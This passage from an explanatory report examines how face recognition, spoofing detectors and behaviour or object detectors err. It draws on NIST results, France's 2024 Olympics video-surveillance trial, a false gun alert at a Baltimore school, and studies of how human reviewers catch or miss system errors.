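$1{,}000 \times 20{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 200$ for 1,000 women

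$1{,}000 \times 80{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 8$ for 1,000 men

Women make up a fifth of this gallery and account for 96% of the false matches.

The size of the differentials in everyday use is uncertain. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that cameras, lighting and labelling errors may also differ between countries. Ratios between small groups, such as the 358 in the table, are especially noisy. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation that his company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. He has a commercial interest in a low number, and no published test supports his figure, but he may see operational data that NIST doesn't have.

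Critics have also objected that NIST's pictures are too good to represent real deployments. NIST replies that the differentials appear even with good pictures, and that poor pictures may widen or narrow them, depending on the algorithm. The federation sees some evidence that the differentials widen as the task gets harder. Nobody should therefore assume that a ratio measured in a laboratory will hold on a particular street.

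Even so, a ratio as large as NIST reports would matter a great deal to an officer. In the street example, nine true alerts and five false ones gave a precision of 64%. If everyone there belonged to a group with 23 times the false positive rate, the system would raise about 115 false alerts and precision would fall to 7%.

Operators cannot see any of this from a single alert. They can ask for test results by group for the exact version they use, and can record who sets off false alerts to reveal any pattern. NIST recommends setting the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate, which protects that group but causes more misses in the others.

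### Faulty records

Poor images in the gallery can cause errors, as can poor images from the camera. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters, relied partly on low-quality gallery photographs. Unlike a bad search image, which affects one search, a bad gallery image affects every search until somebody replaces it. If the same watchlist entry keeps causing false alerts, the operator should report it for removal.

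Photographs also go out of date. Grother reports results for an algorithm that the US company Clearview AI submitted in 2024, tested on a gallery of 1.6 million. Among people enrolled as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. It did best on people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and some competing algorithms handled ageing much better. An operator can check the date on the record and look for a newer photograph. The text of a record can also be out of date. If the police have already arrested the person or withdrawn the warrant, a correct match leads to a needless stop.

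Some records have the wrong name attached, so the software can match two pictures correctly and still identify the wrong person. Such errors also distort accuracy tests. In results from a gallery of 12 million mugshots, Grother traces some of the highest scores between supposed strangers to one person enrolled under two identities. The software had matched those pictures correctly, but the test counted a false positive. In NIST's demographic gallery, about a thousand of the 350,000 people have photographs with conflicting entries for sex, because of a typing error or a change in what the person reported.

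A morph is a deliberately faulty record that blends two people's faces into one image, so that both people can match a passport containing it. Detectors that examine only the image do poorly on morphing methods they were not trained on. According to Grother, comparing the passport picture with a live photograph at the border works more generally, because the comparison can use information about identity as well as traces of editing.

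In Jacksonville, Florida, police arrested an innocent man because the search image did not show the offender. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes how a sex offender used a dating app to contact an undercover officer he believed to be a 13-year-old girl, and sent two photographs he had taken from another man's Facebook page. The sheriff's office searched a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, received a candidate, and arrested the man in the pictures, a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant.

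The software seems to have made no error in this case, since the man it returned was the man in the photographs, although Biometric Update discusses the case alongside false matches such as the one behind Robert Dillon's arrest in nearby Jacksonville Beach. A higher threshold would not have prevented the arrest, and a skilled reviewer would have confirmed the match. The mistake was to assume that whoever appeared in the pictures had also sent them. Before acting on any match, an investigator has to establish how the picture is connected with the crime, which in this case meant finding out who controlled the account.

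### Fingerprints, irises and voices

Fingerprint systems have similar problems at capture, where dry or worn skin, smudges and partial contact with the scanner remove detail and cause misses. When people cooperate, errors can be rare. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to n fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* gives a miss rate of one in 1,000 for the company Tech5, on index fingers searched against 1.6 million images with a false positive identification rate of at most one in 1,000. Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* reports no misses for another company, Dermalog, at the same false positive limit with flat prints of several fingers. These figures don't apply to marks left at crime scenes, which are often partial and smeared.

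Iris systems need a close, sharp picture. Reflections, low resolution and drooping eyelids interfere, and Grother notes that brown eyes need near-infrared light. The cameras therefore suit a checkpoint better than a street. NIST's ongoing test, *IREX 10*, ranks iris algorithms by their misses at a false positive identification rate of one in 100. That rate is ten times the limit in the fingerprint results, so the two sets of miss rates aren't directly comparable. Identical twins have different fingerprints and different irises, so both systems avoid the worst of the lookalike problem.

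Voice systems miss true matches when the recording is short or noisy, when the speaker is ill, or when the two samples come from different microphones or phone lines. Relatives can sound alike. If a recording contains two speakers, the system may analyse the wrong one, as it may with two faces in one frame, so the operator should check whose speech it analysed. An operator without special training can at least listen to the recordings, but few could usefully compare two fingerprints or irises, so a doubtful result from those systems has to go to a specialist or to a different form of identification.

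### What spoofing detectors report

A spoofing object is a photograph, mask or other fake that someone presents to a biometric sensor. A spoofing detector estimates whether the sample comes from a live person at the sensor. It outputs "genuine" or "attack", or a score that the system compares with a threshold. This result is separate from the similarity score. A good photograph of the right person may well produce a high similarity score, and a stranger standing in front of the camera should pass the spoofing check.

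Detectors have two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine users it rejects as attacks. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Testers report the first rate separately for each kind of fake, because a detector that catches nearly all printed photographs may still accept many masks.

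As with watchlists, most warnings can be false when the base rate of attacks is low. Suppose 10,000 people use a gate, ten of them present a fake, and the detector accepts 10% of fakes and rejects 1% of genuine users. It catches nine fakes and stops about 100 genuine users, so about 92% of its warnings are false. Staff who get a warning should ask the person to try again while they watch, and check the identity document by hand if the warning persists.

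### Failure modes at a glance

| Cause | Usual error | Can the operator see it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, bad light, heavy compression | False negative; wrong faces at the top of a candidate list | Yes | Get the original file or a better frame |
| Very small face | False negative or false positive | Not if the screen enlarges it | Check the size in pixels; don't search if it is tiny |
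| Turned or covered face | False negative or false positive | Yes | Look for another frame |
| Several faces in the frame | Search for the wrong person | Yes | Check which face the software cropped |
| Photograph of a screen | False negative | Usually | Export the original |
| Edited search image | False negative or false positive | Sometimes | Search with the original; label edited copies |
| Twin, sibling or lookalike | False positive | Rarely | Look for distinguishing marks and for evidence unrelated to the face |
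| Differences between groups | False positives, more often in some groups | No | Ask for test results by group; record false alerts |
| Old gallery photograph | False negative | Yes, from its date | Find a newer one |
| Poor gallery photograph | False negative, or repeated false positives | Yes | Report the entry |
| Wrong name on a record | Correct match, wrong identity | No | Confirm the name from another source |
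| Stolen photograph | Correct match, wrong suspect | No | Establish who used the picture |
| Spoofing object | Impostor accepted | Sometimes | Check the person and the document directly |

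## What makes behaviour and object detectors err?

After a face match, an officer has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. After an alert from a behaviour or object detector, the officer has to decide both whether the software detected what was in the scene correctly and whether the detection means what the alert implies. For example, the software may correctly detect a suitcase with nobody beside it in a station, but the suitcase isn't abandoned because its owner is standing two metres away, out of shot.

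Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement indicates what people take it to indicate. It varies a good deal between detectors. It is high when a detector warns of danger to a person on a railway track, because the person is in danger whatever their reason for being there. It is lower when an unattended suitcase is treated as a sign of a bomb, because such suitcases are seldom bombs. It is lowest when software infers emotion or intent from a face.

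### A correct measurement and a wrong inference

Suppose airport software measures how far passengers lower their eyebrows, and alerts staff to "possible aggression" whenever someone scowls. In one day, 400 of 10,000 passengers scowl, and the software flags all 400 and nobody else. A tester who checked the video for scowls would report perfect accuracy.

Suppose 300 of the 400 passengers flagged for scowling are squinting at the departures board, concentrating or in pain. The other 100 are angry, nearly all of them about a delayed flight, and one is about to hit somebody. The software measured everyone's eyebrows correctly, but 399 of its alerts are wrong about intent. It also misses another 300 passengers who are angry but not scowling, and it would miss someone who calmly plans violence.

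A scowl alert helps staff identify violent passengers only if those passengers scowl more often than others. Better cameras wouldn't help, because image quality isn't causing the errors. A higher threshold would limit alerts to deeper scowls, which is useful only if violent people scowl more deeply than people who scowl for other reasons, such as a headache.

An operator should ask what the supplier compared the software's output with. A comparison with measured facial movements tests only whether the software detects those movements correctly. If the comparison was with onlookers' opinions of who looks angry, it tests whether the software agrees with the onlookers, who may be wrong in the same way. Testing an inference about violence requires a record of what the people did next.

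### Evidence on emotion and intent

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that a person's face shows what they feel. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but the way they express an emotion varies between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation. Similar facial movements also accompany different emotions, and a scowl often expresses something other than an emotion.

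Some companies have tried software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews. According to a review described in *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (Association for Psychological Science, 2019), such software might detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning.

A later study used machine learning to compare the faces famous actors make when portraying emotions. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* reports that the actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion and similar faces for different ones, which is evidence against a one-to-one match between scowling and anger. The study doesn't give an error rate for any commercial product, and good actors may avoid the obvious expression on purpose.

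Other psychologists, including Dacher Keltner of the University of California, Berkeley, defend a closer link between faces and feelings. Keltner co-wrote a reply to Barrett that defended research in Darwin's tradition, which treats expressions as evolved behaviour. The reply predates the 2019 review, so it doesn't address the evidence collected there. Even if a scowl always meant anger, airport staff would still need evidence that anger predicts violence, and 99 of the 100 angry, scowling passengers in the example were harmless.

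People have also struggled to infer intent from behaviour. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. In *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cited reviews of more than 400 studies in which people detected deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed with the recommendation to limit funding. In 2017 the auditors examined the TSA's revised list of 36 behavioural signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. The audits concerned human observers, but software that looked for the same signs would also need valid evidence for them.

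### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

Most behaviour detectors look for simpler things than intent, and a French trial produced counts of how they performed in public places. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse live camera footage at sporting, recreational and cultural events, but ruled out face recognition. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes used the software before, during and after the 2024 Olympics.

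The software looked for eight kinds of event: entry into a forbidden zone, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, firearms, fires and people on the ground after a fall. The official evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) reported the results in January 2025 in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*.

The committee distinguishes between technical and operational false positives. In a technical false positive, the software misreads the scene. In an operational one, it correctly detects what it was set to detect, but the event is of no interest, as when a maintenance worker walks on the tracks. The table counts only technical false positives as false. Its last column gives the alerts that the operator considered relevant, where the committee reports them.

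| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False | Share false | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% | – |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% | – |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
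| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 | 62% | 21 |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% | – |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% | – |

At RATP, technical errors were a smaller problem than correct alerts that were of little use to staff. Of its 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, 516 were technical errors and 1,569 were correct detections, but staff passed only 14 to the security command post. Removing every technical error would have raised the share of relevant alerts from 0.7% to 0.9%. RATP attributes the low number passed on partly to the many staff already on the spot, which meant the cameras added little.

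SNCF's abandoned-object alerts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. During the Olympics, 102 of the 270 alerts were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment. SNCF considered a bucket or a broom irrelevant and an opaque bag potentially relevant, because nobody can see inside it. Each operator set its own criteria, so the rows of the table are only roughly comparable.

The report says that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 Olympic alerts were true positives, but its own counts allow at most 78%. SNCF counted 660 correct forbidden-zone alerts across all six events. Even if all of them came from the Olympics, adding the 102 correct alerts for objects and five for dense crowds gives only 767.

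Operators found alerts about forbidden zones and wrong-way movement the most useful, especially for detecting people on railway tracks at night. SNCF and RATP badly wanted a detector for abandoned objects, since SNCF sets up security cordons for about 14,000 of them a year. The committee judged that the detector still produced too many unjustified alerts to be of much use, although SNCF said its staff tolerated them well.

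Fire and fall detection performed worst. During setup, the Paris police found that the fall detector confused people with any object of similar size, and they didn't use it in operations. Wintics, which supplied the software in Paris, acknowledged the weakness and said it was already known when the contract was awarded. The interior ministry thought the test worthwhile anyway.

Alerts rarely led to action on the ground. SNCF intervened three times during the Olympics, each time because someone had entered a forbidden zone. It intervened once during the Paralympics, when it cordoned off an abandoned object and sent in a dog team. The Paris police said 55 of their 431 Paralympic alerts prompted some action by the control room, but the committee credits the software with only one police intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The committee concludes that the system's operational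 value was limited but real.

### Guns, toys and a sword in Cannes

Cannes used different software, from Videtics, and was the only place to test gun detection. Wintics had chosen not to offer gun detection because its version wasn't good enough.

During the film festival, the Cannes system raised 37,194 alarms across all event types. One municipal police officer per shift was on duty to handle them. Staff processed 25,639 alarms, none of which required sending anyone to the scene. They left nearly a third unprocessed, so a real emergency could have gone unnoticed even if the software had detected it.

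The gun detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses. It also missed some guns that police officers were carrying, especially those held close to the body. It did better at the Christmas market, after the town chose lower cameras and Videtics improved the settings. There it detected toy guns and the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

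A detector that flags a soldier's rifle has identified the weapon correctly, but the rifle doesn't indicate an attack. Flagging a toy gun as a real one is an error, although a person might make the same mistake from that distance. In Cannes, only one alert led officers to check in person. They went to the market's funfair and found an unsharpened katana that someone had won at a stall.

### What in the scene misled the software

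Many false alerts came from drawing a detection zone on a flat picture. When someone stands on a railway platform, their head and chest can overlap the track in the image, so the software reports a person on the line. The operator can draw the zone more tightly, but the software may then miss someone sitting on the platform edge, who is in danger and also only partly overlaps the track in the image.

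Camera position involves similar compromises. A high camera is harder to steal or damage but shows people smaller and from a steeper angle. The Paris police found that software using high cameras counted tightly packed people poorly. Cameras too close to a crowd also worked poorly, because they didn't capture whole bodies. Results were generally better in corridors and other enclosed spaces than in the open.

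Weather and light changed between setup and use. Technicians adjusted the system for the Olympics in fine weather. When it rained, the software mistook puddles for abandoned objects, and operators had to turn some cameras off for a time. The software also worked much less well at night. Fire detectors reacted to car headlights, emergency vehicles' flashing lights, illuminated signs and low sunlight reflecting off fountains.

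At Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing and canoeing venue outside Paris, moving branches, animals and insects set off intruder alerts. In stations, the software at first flagged passengers getting on and off trains as people on the tracks. Of SNCF's 168 false object alerts during the Olympics, station furniture caused 94, and reflections, puddles or other effects of the surroundings caused 35. More seriously, the software sometimes classed people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

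Abandoned luggage is difficult partly because the software may not identify anyone. It can miss an owner who is sitting down, wears clothes the colour of the floor or has their legs hidden behind the bags, and then raise a false alert. If the owner leaves and a stranger stops beside the bag, the software can't distinguish the two people and may raise no alert. It works best when the area around the bag is empty, which is rare in a busy station.

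Some errors had purely technical causes. A knocked camera no longer points at the zone drawn for it, and a slow mobile connection delivers too few frames. During a marathon in Cannes, the direction detector had its directions reversed, and Videtics didn't fix it before the race ended.

Neither company's software marked on the screen what had triggered an alert, so the operator had to work it out from the image and the type of event. RATP would have liked such a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without being influenced by one.

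In SNCF's 23-day preparatory phase, 437 of 662 alerts (66%) were false. Across the six later events, 43% of alerts for forbidden zones and abandoned objects combined were false. The software couldn't learn from its mistakes during the trial, and the committee attributes the improvement to better settings and more practised users. Some of the old errors are therefore likely to return when an operator moves a working system to a new site.

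### Why missed events are hard to count

All these figures cover only alerts that appeared on a screen. As with live face recognition, a miss leaves no record unless somebody notices it another way. Fires, falls and attacks are also rare at any one camera, so even a long trial may include very few.

To count misses directly, people have to watch all the footage and compare what they see with the alerts. The operators in France seldom had the staff to do this. SNCF later reviewed its incident reports and found none that had happened in view of a camera while the software was set to detect that type of incident. It also investigated overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set to detect dense crowds had a view in which the software could have detected it. Because of this gap in coverage, the case can't be used to judge how well the software detects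 crowds.

The Paris police carried out no checks for missed events on their own initiative. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols inside the forbidden zone. When the committee asked whether there had been others, the police checked and found none. Two patrols are too few to show that the software rarely misses intruders, because a detector that misses half of them would still detect both patrols a quarter of the time.

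High thresholds made a lack of alerts harder to interpret. Operators often set the threshold for crowd density high, for instance at more than five people per square metre, to avoid disturbing staff. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Zero alerts could mean that no dangerous movement took place or that the software did not flag one.

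The committee wanted staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden zone. This gives a known number of true events, as the National Physical Laboratory's paid walkers did for face recognition. It takes many repetitions, because a detector that catches all ten of ten staged intrusions could still miss about a quarter of intrusions in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Staged events may also be easier to detect than real ones, since an actor is less likely to hide behind a pillar.

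### What has happened since the trial

In February 2025 the French Sénat reported that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, though it noted that all four users had praised the technology. Parliament has since extended the trial twice, after a first attempt failed. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, the Constitutional Council struck out an extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no connection with the transport bill that contained it.

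A later law moved the end date to December 2027, and the "RIPOST" law of 18 August 2026 moved it to the end of 2030. The RIPOST law also allows the software to be used at buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations for these sites last up to three months and can be renewed, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). In early October 2026, lawyers were still waiting for the interior ministry's list of sites.

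The evaluation came up in the debate. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* quotes the senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie, who objected that the software doesn't work for crowd movements or weapons and is uneven for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software an indispensable tool that merely helps staff who face a multitude of screens. Both descriptions are compatible with the committee's report, which found large differences between types of event and so doesn't support a single verdict on the software.

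Başhoruz (2026) reports in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* that the transport minister has mentioned the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and Marseille's main station as possible sites. Extra furniture and puddles produced false alerts at the Gare du Nord during the Olympics, and it's unclear whether anyone will measure how the software performs there this time. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), La Quadrature du Net asks whether the evaluation committee will continue and which companies will supply the systems.

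### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore in the United States, raised an alert for a student with a packet of crisps. The system, made by Omnilert, searches footage from more than 7,000 cameras across the school district for objects that look like firearms. The student, Taki Allen, said he was holding the packet with two hands and one finger out, according to a CNN report republished by KVIA. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way he held it.

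The people whose job it was to review the alert recognised the error almost at once. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives the sequence:

- At 7.04 pm, the system sent the alert for review.
- By 7.06 pm, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a safe schools facilitator with the county police had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
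- At 7.17 pm, the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The officer called the local police station because it was after school hours.
- At 7.23 pm, the first police officer arrived, in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisp packet.

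The police came because the principal didn't know that the safety team had cancelled the alert, as a district spokesperson acknowledged. Under the district's procedure, the safety team contacts the police only after confirming an alert. But the system also notifies principals and other staff of alerts and cancellations, for information only. The principal acted on the alert 11 minutes after the cancellation. Officers arrived in response to a report of a person with a weapon, although three reviewers had dismissed the object in the camera image.

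Body camera footage shows the officers questioning the alert at the scene, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The police defended their response, and Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked. That claim is partly right, because the system is supposed to send doubtful images to a person, and the review took two minutes. But the software misread the packet, and the system sent an unreviewed gun alert to people who had no part in reviewing it. Holding those notifications until the safety team had decided would have kept this alert from reaching the principal.

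The district decided to remind staff of the procedure in annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns to the head of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police said they would remind school officers what to do after hours. A few weeks later, police responded to another Omnilert alert at nearby Parkville High School, where they moved students, searched and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

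Councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him cases in which the system helped prevent bad outcomes. The joint statement doesn't describe those cases or give the number of alerts, the share that reviewers cancelled or the number of real guns found. Without those figures, a principal who receives an alert can't tell how likely it is that the detected object is a gun.

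## How well do people catch the system's errors?

The reviewers in Baltimore County took about two minutes to reject a crisp packet that the software had classed as a gun. A false face match is usually harder to spot, because the software pairs faces that look alike. Psychologists have measured how often people spot false matches when they can see the system's answer and when they can't.

### Untrained reviewers and real false matches

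Edakoth and colleagues built their test from errors that four commercial algorithms had made. They compared passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, removed the twins, and sorted each algorithm's false matches into three bands by score. Pairs in the lowest band pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 but fail a threshold with a rate of one in 10,000. The middle band runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the highest from one in 100,000 to one in a million. With one exception, they took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band to get the hardest cases.

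Each of the 801 volunteers saw 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each band and three true pairs. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that it showed different people to "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person. They had no time limit and did not know what the algorithm had decided. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

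| Band (false match rate) | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle percentage is calculated from the published d' and c. At the strictest setting, detection fell from about 91% to 79%, while acceptance more than doubled. The paper's data don't support the claim in its discussion that detection fell by more than half.

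A stricter threshold removes the pairs that look only somewhat alike, so the remaining false matches are the pairs that look most alike. This alone doesn't justify a police force choosing a looser threshold to help its reviewers. The next table applies the acceptance rates to a million comparisons of different people, assuming that reviewers also accept 21% of the rare pairs beyond the highest band.

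| False match rate | False matches | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 2 | 21% |

The strictest setting leaves about a fortieth as many errors after review as the loosest, but a reviewer who faces a false match there is more than twice as likely to accept it. Live police systems are stricter still, with roughly one false alert per five billion comparisons in London this year, far beyond the hardest band in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse at that level, though they had too few faces to find pairs that hard.

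The four algorithms had similar error rates, but reviewers caught some algorithms' errors more often than others'. Going by the published figures, reviewers accepted about 17% of false matches in the highest band from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. The researchers suggest that some algorithms may rely on more of the facial features that people use, and so make errors that people share. That is plausible, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces, and one very convincing pair could account for much of the gap.

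The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true pairs. These were hard cases, the lowest-scoring true pairs above the strictest threshold, but by design they all scored higher than every false match. At that threshold, the algorithm would have made no mistakes on these 12 pairs, while a reviewer who could overrule it would have rejected a third of its correct matches.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its figures apply to police work. All the photographs were sharp, frontal and evenly lit, which street pictures rarely are. The experiment also used three false pairs for every true one, which may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different". In London, by contrast, most of the alerts officers see are correct.

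### Candidate lists and professional reviewers

Reviewing a candidate list is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) simulated the check for people applying for a second passport under another name. Software searched over a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide they were absent.

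| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have caught no fraud but would have scored 50%, slightly better than the review staff, who check about 60 such lists a day in their normal work. Accuracy was unrelated to years of service, and individual passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

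The examiners missed the applicant's older photograph about as often as everyone else. Their advantage was that they seldom picked a wrong face, the error that sends police to an innocent person. Because only seven examiners took part, the size of this advantage is uncertain, and the experiment can't show whether it came from training, experience or natural ability.

Natural ability matters. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave a candidate-list test of this kind to seven super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces. The super-recognisers scored 76%, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance.

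Part of the difficulty is ageing, since the two photographs of each adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average. But participants also made many errors on lists that didn't contain the applicant, where ageing can't be the reason. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the size of the database, which gives the software many lookalikes to select from.

Professional reviewers make mistakes even without a list. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the person in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

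### What changes when reviewers see the answer

In practice, reviewers usually know what the system has decided. An early study of how this affects their accuracy, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), put a label such as "same" or "different" beside each pair of faces. The labels came from an imaginary algorithm that was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People were less accurate when the label was wrong. The researchers suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

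Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested that explanation in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information. The results cover the 343 volunteers who correctly judged two easy pairs of celebrities.

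| Label | False pairs accepted | True pairs recognised | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

After reading the label "same person", volunteers shifted their criterion and needed less resemblance to agree. The shift was large enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain" that two strangers were one person. Neither label reliably changed sensitivity, which should have dropped under both if the labels had distracted people.

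The booklets credited the labels either to a computer or to another person. The two had almost identical effects, although 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications and only 8% distrusted a computer's. The automation bias in this experiment was therefore not specific to automation.

Anything that makes the comparison harder seems to increase the label's influence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human*, found that labels had more influence when the faces wore masks. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) report a similar effect when people are rushed, in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Both conditions apply to an officer who has a few seconds to judge a partly covered face.

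Reviewers are sometimes right to lean towards the system's answer, though. If a system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time should usually defer to it. The labels in these two experiments were poor or worthless, and nobody told the volunteers how accurate the labels were. The experiments therefore show that labels sway people, but not whether people rely too much on a good system.

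Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments that came closer to real use. They simulated recognition systems of different accuracy, using a real algorithm's scores to choose most of the face pairs that the simulated systems would get wrong. In most of the experiments, they told participants exactly how accurate the system was. Everyone judged 84 pairs alone, and then the assisted groups judged another 84 with the system's answer on screen.

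When the system was more than 90% accurate, people did better with it than without it, but on average they never did as well as the system alone. In the first two experiments in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), the pooled accuracy of 101 participants rose from 75.8% alone to 85.0% with a system that got 82 of the 84 pairs right.

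Those percentages imply that the average participant made between 12 and 13 errors when using the system. At most two of these can have come from accepting a wrong answer, so at least ten came from overruling a correct one.

The same participants also often missed the system's mistakes, even in the fifth experiment, where the researchers had the system fail on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. So reviewers can rely on a system too much and too little within the same half-hour. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared the results with statistical models of teamwork, and some of the least efficient models fitted best.

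Carragher and colleagues tested another 160 participants with a 95% accurate system, and a small number scored 100%, accepting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one. Participants who trusted automation more than they trusted themselves gained more from the system on average, as one would expect when the system is much better than its users. With a poor system, the same trust would presumably do harm.

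### When mismatches are rare

Most experiments present equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs, but at a border nearly everyone carries their own passport. People miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed about 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Researchers later found the effect in professionals too.

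Signal detection theory explains why a sensible person would behave this way. Write p for the share of pairs that are true matches, A for the cost of accepting a mismatch and R for the cost of rejecting a true match. Under the usual assumptions, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{(1-p)A}{pR}\right)$

Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1.5, 90% of pairs are true matches, and both kinds of error are equally serious. The formula gives a criterion of about −1.5, a strong bias towards answering "same". With that criterion, the reviewer judges 91% of pairs correctly but accepts about three-quarters of the mismatches. With a neutral criterion of zero, the reviewer would accept only 23% of mismatches, but overall accuracy would fall to 77%.

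When mismatches are rare, rewarding reviewers for overall accuracy encourages them to accept impostors. If one pair in ten is a mismatch, and accepting a mismatch does nine times as much harm as rejecting a true match, the best criterion is a neutral one that favours neither answer. Reviewers can only apply the right criterion if they know how rare mismatches are and how much each kind of mistake matters.

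Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) combined rare mismatches with a real and very accurate system in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, including 16 mismatches. Participants judged each pair first on their own and then with the system's answer. The researchers told participants that about 10% of pairs were mismatches and that the system had scored over 99.9% on similar faces.

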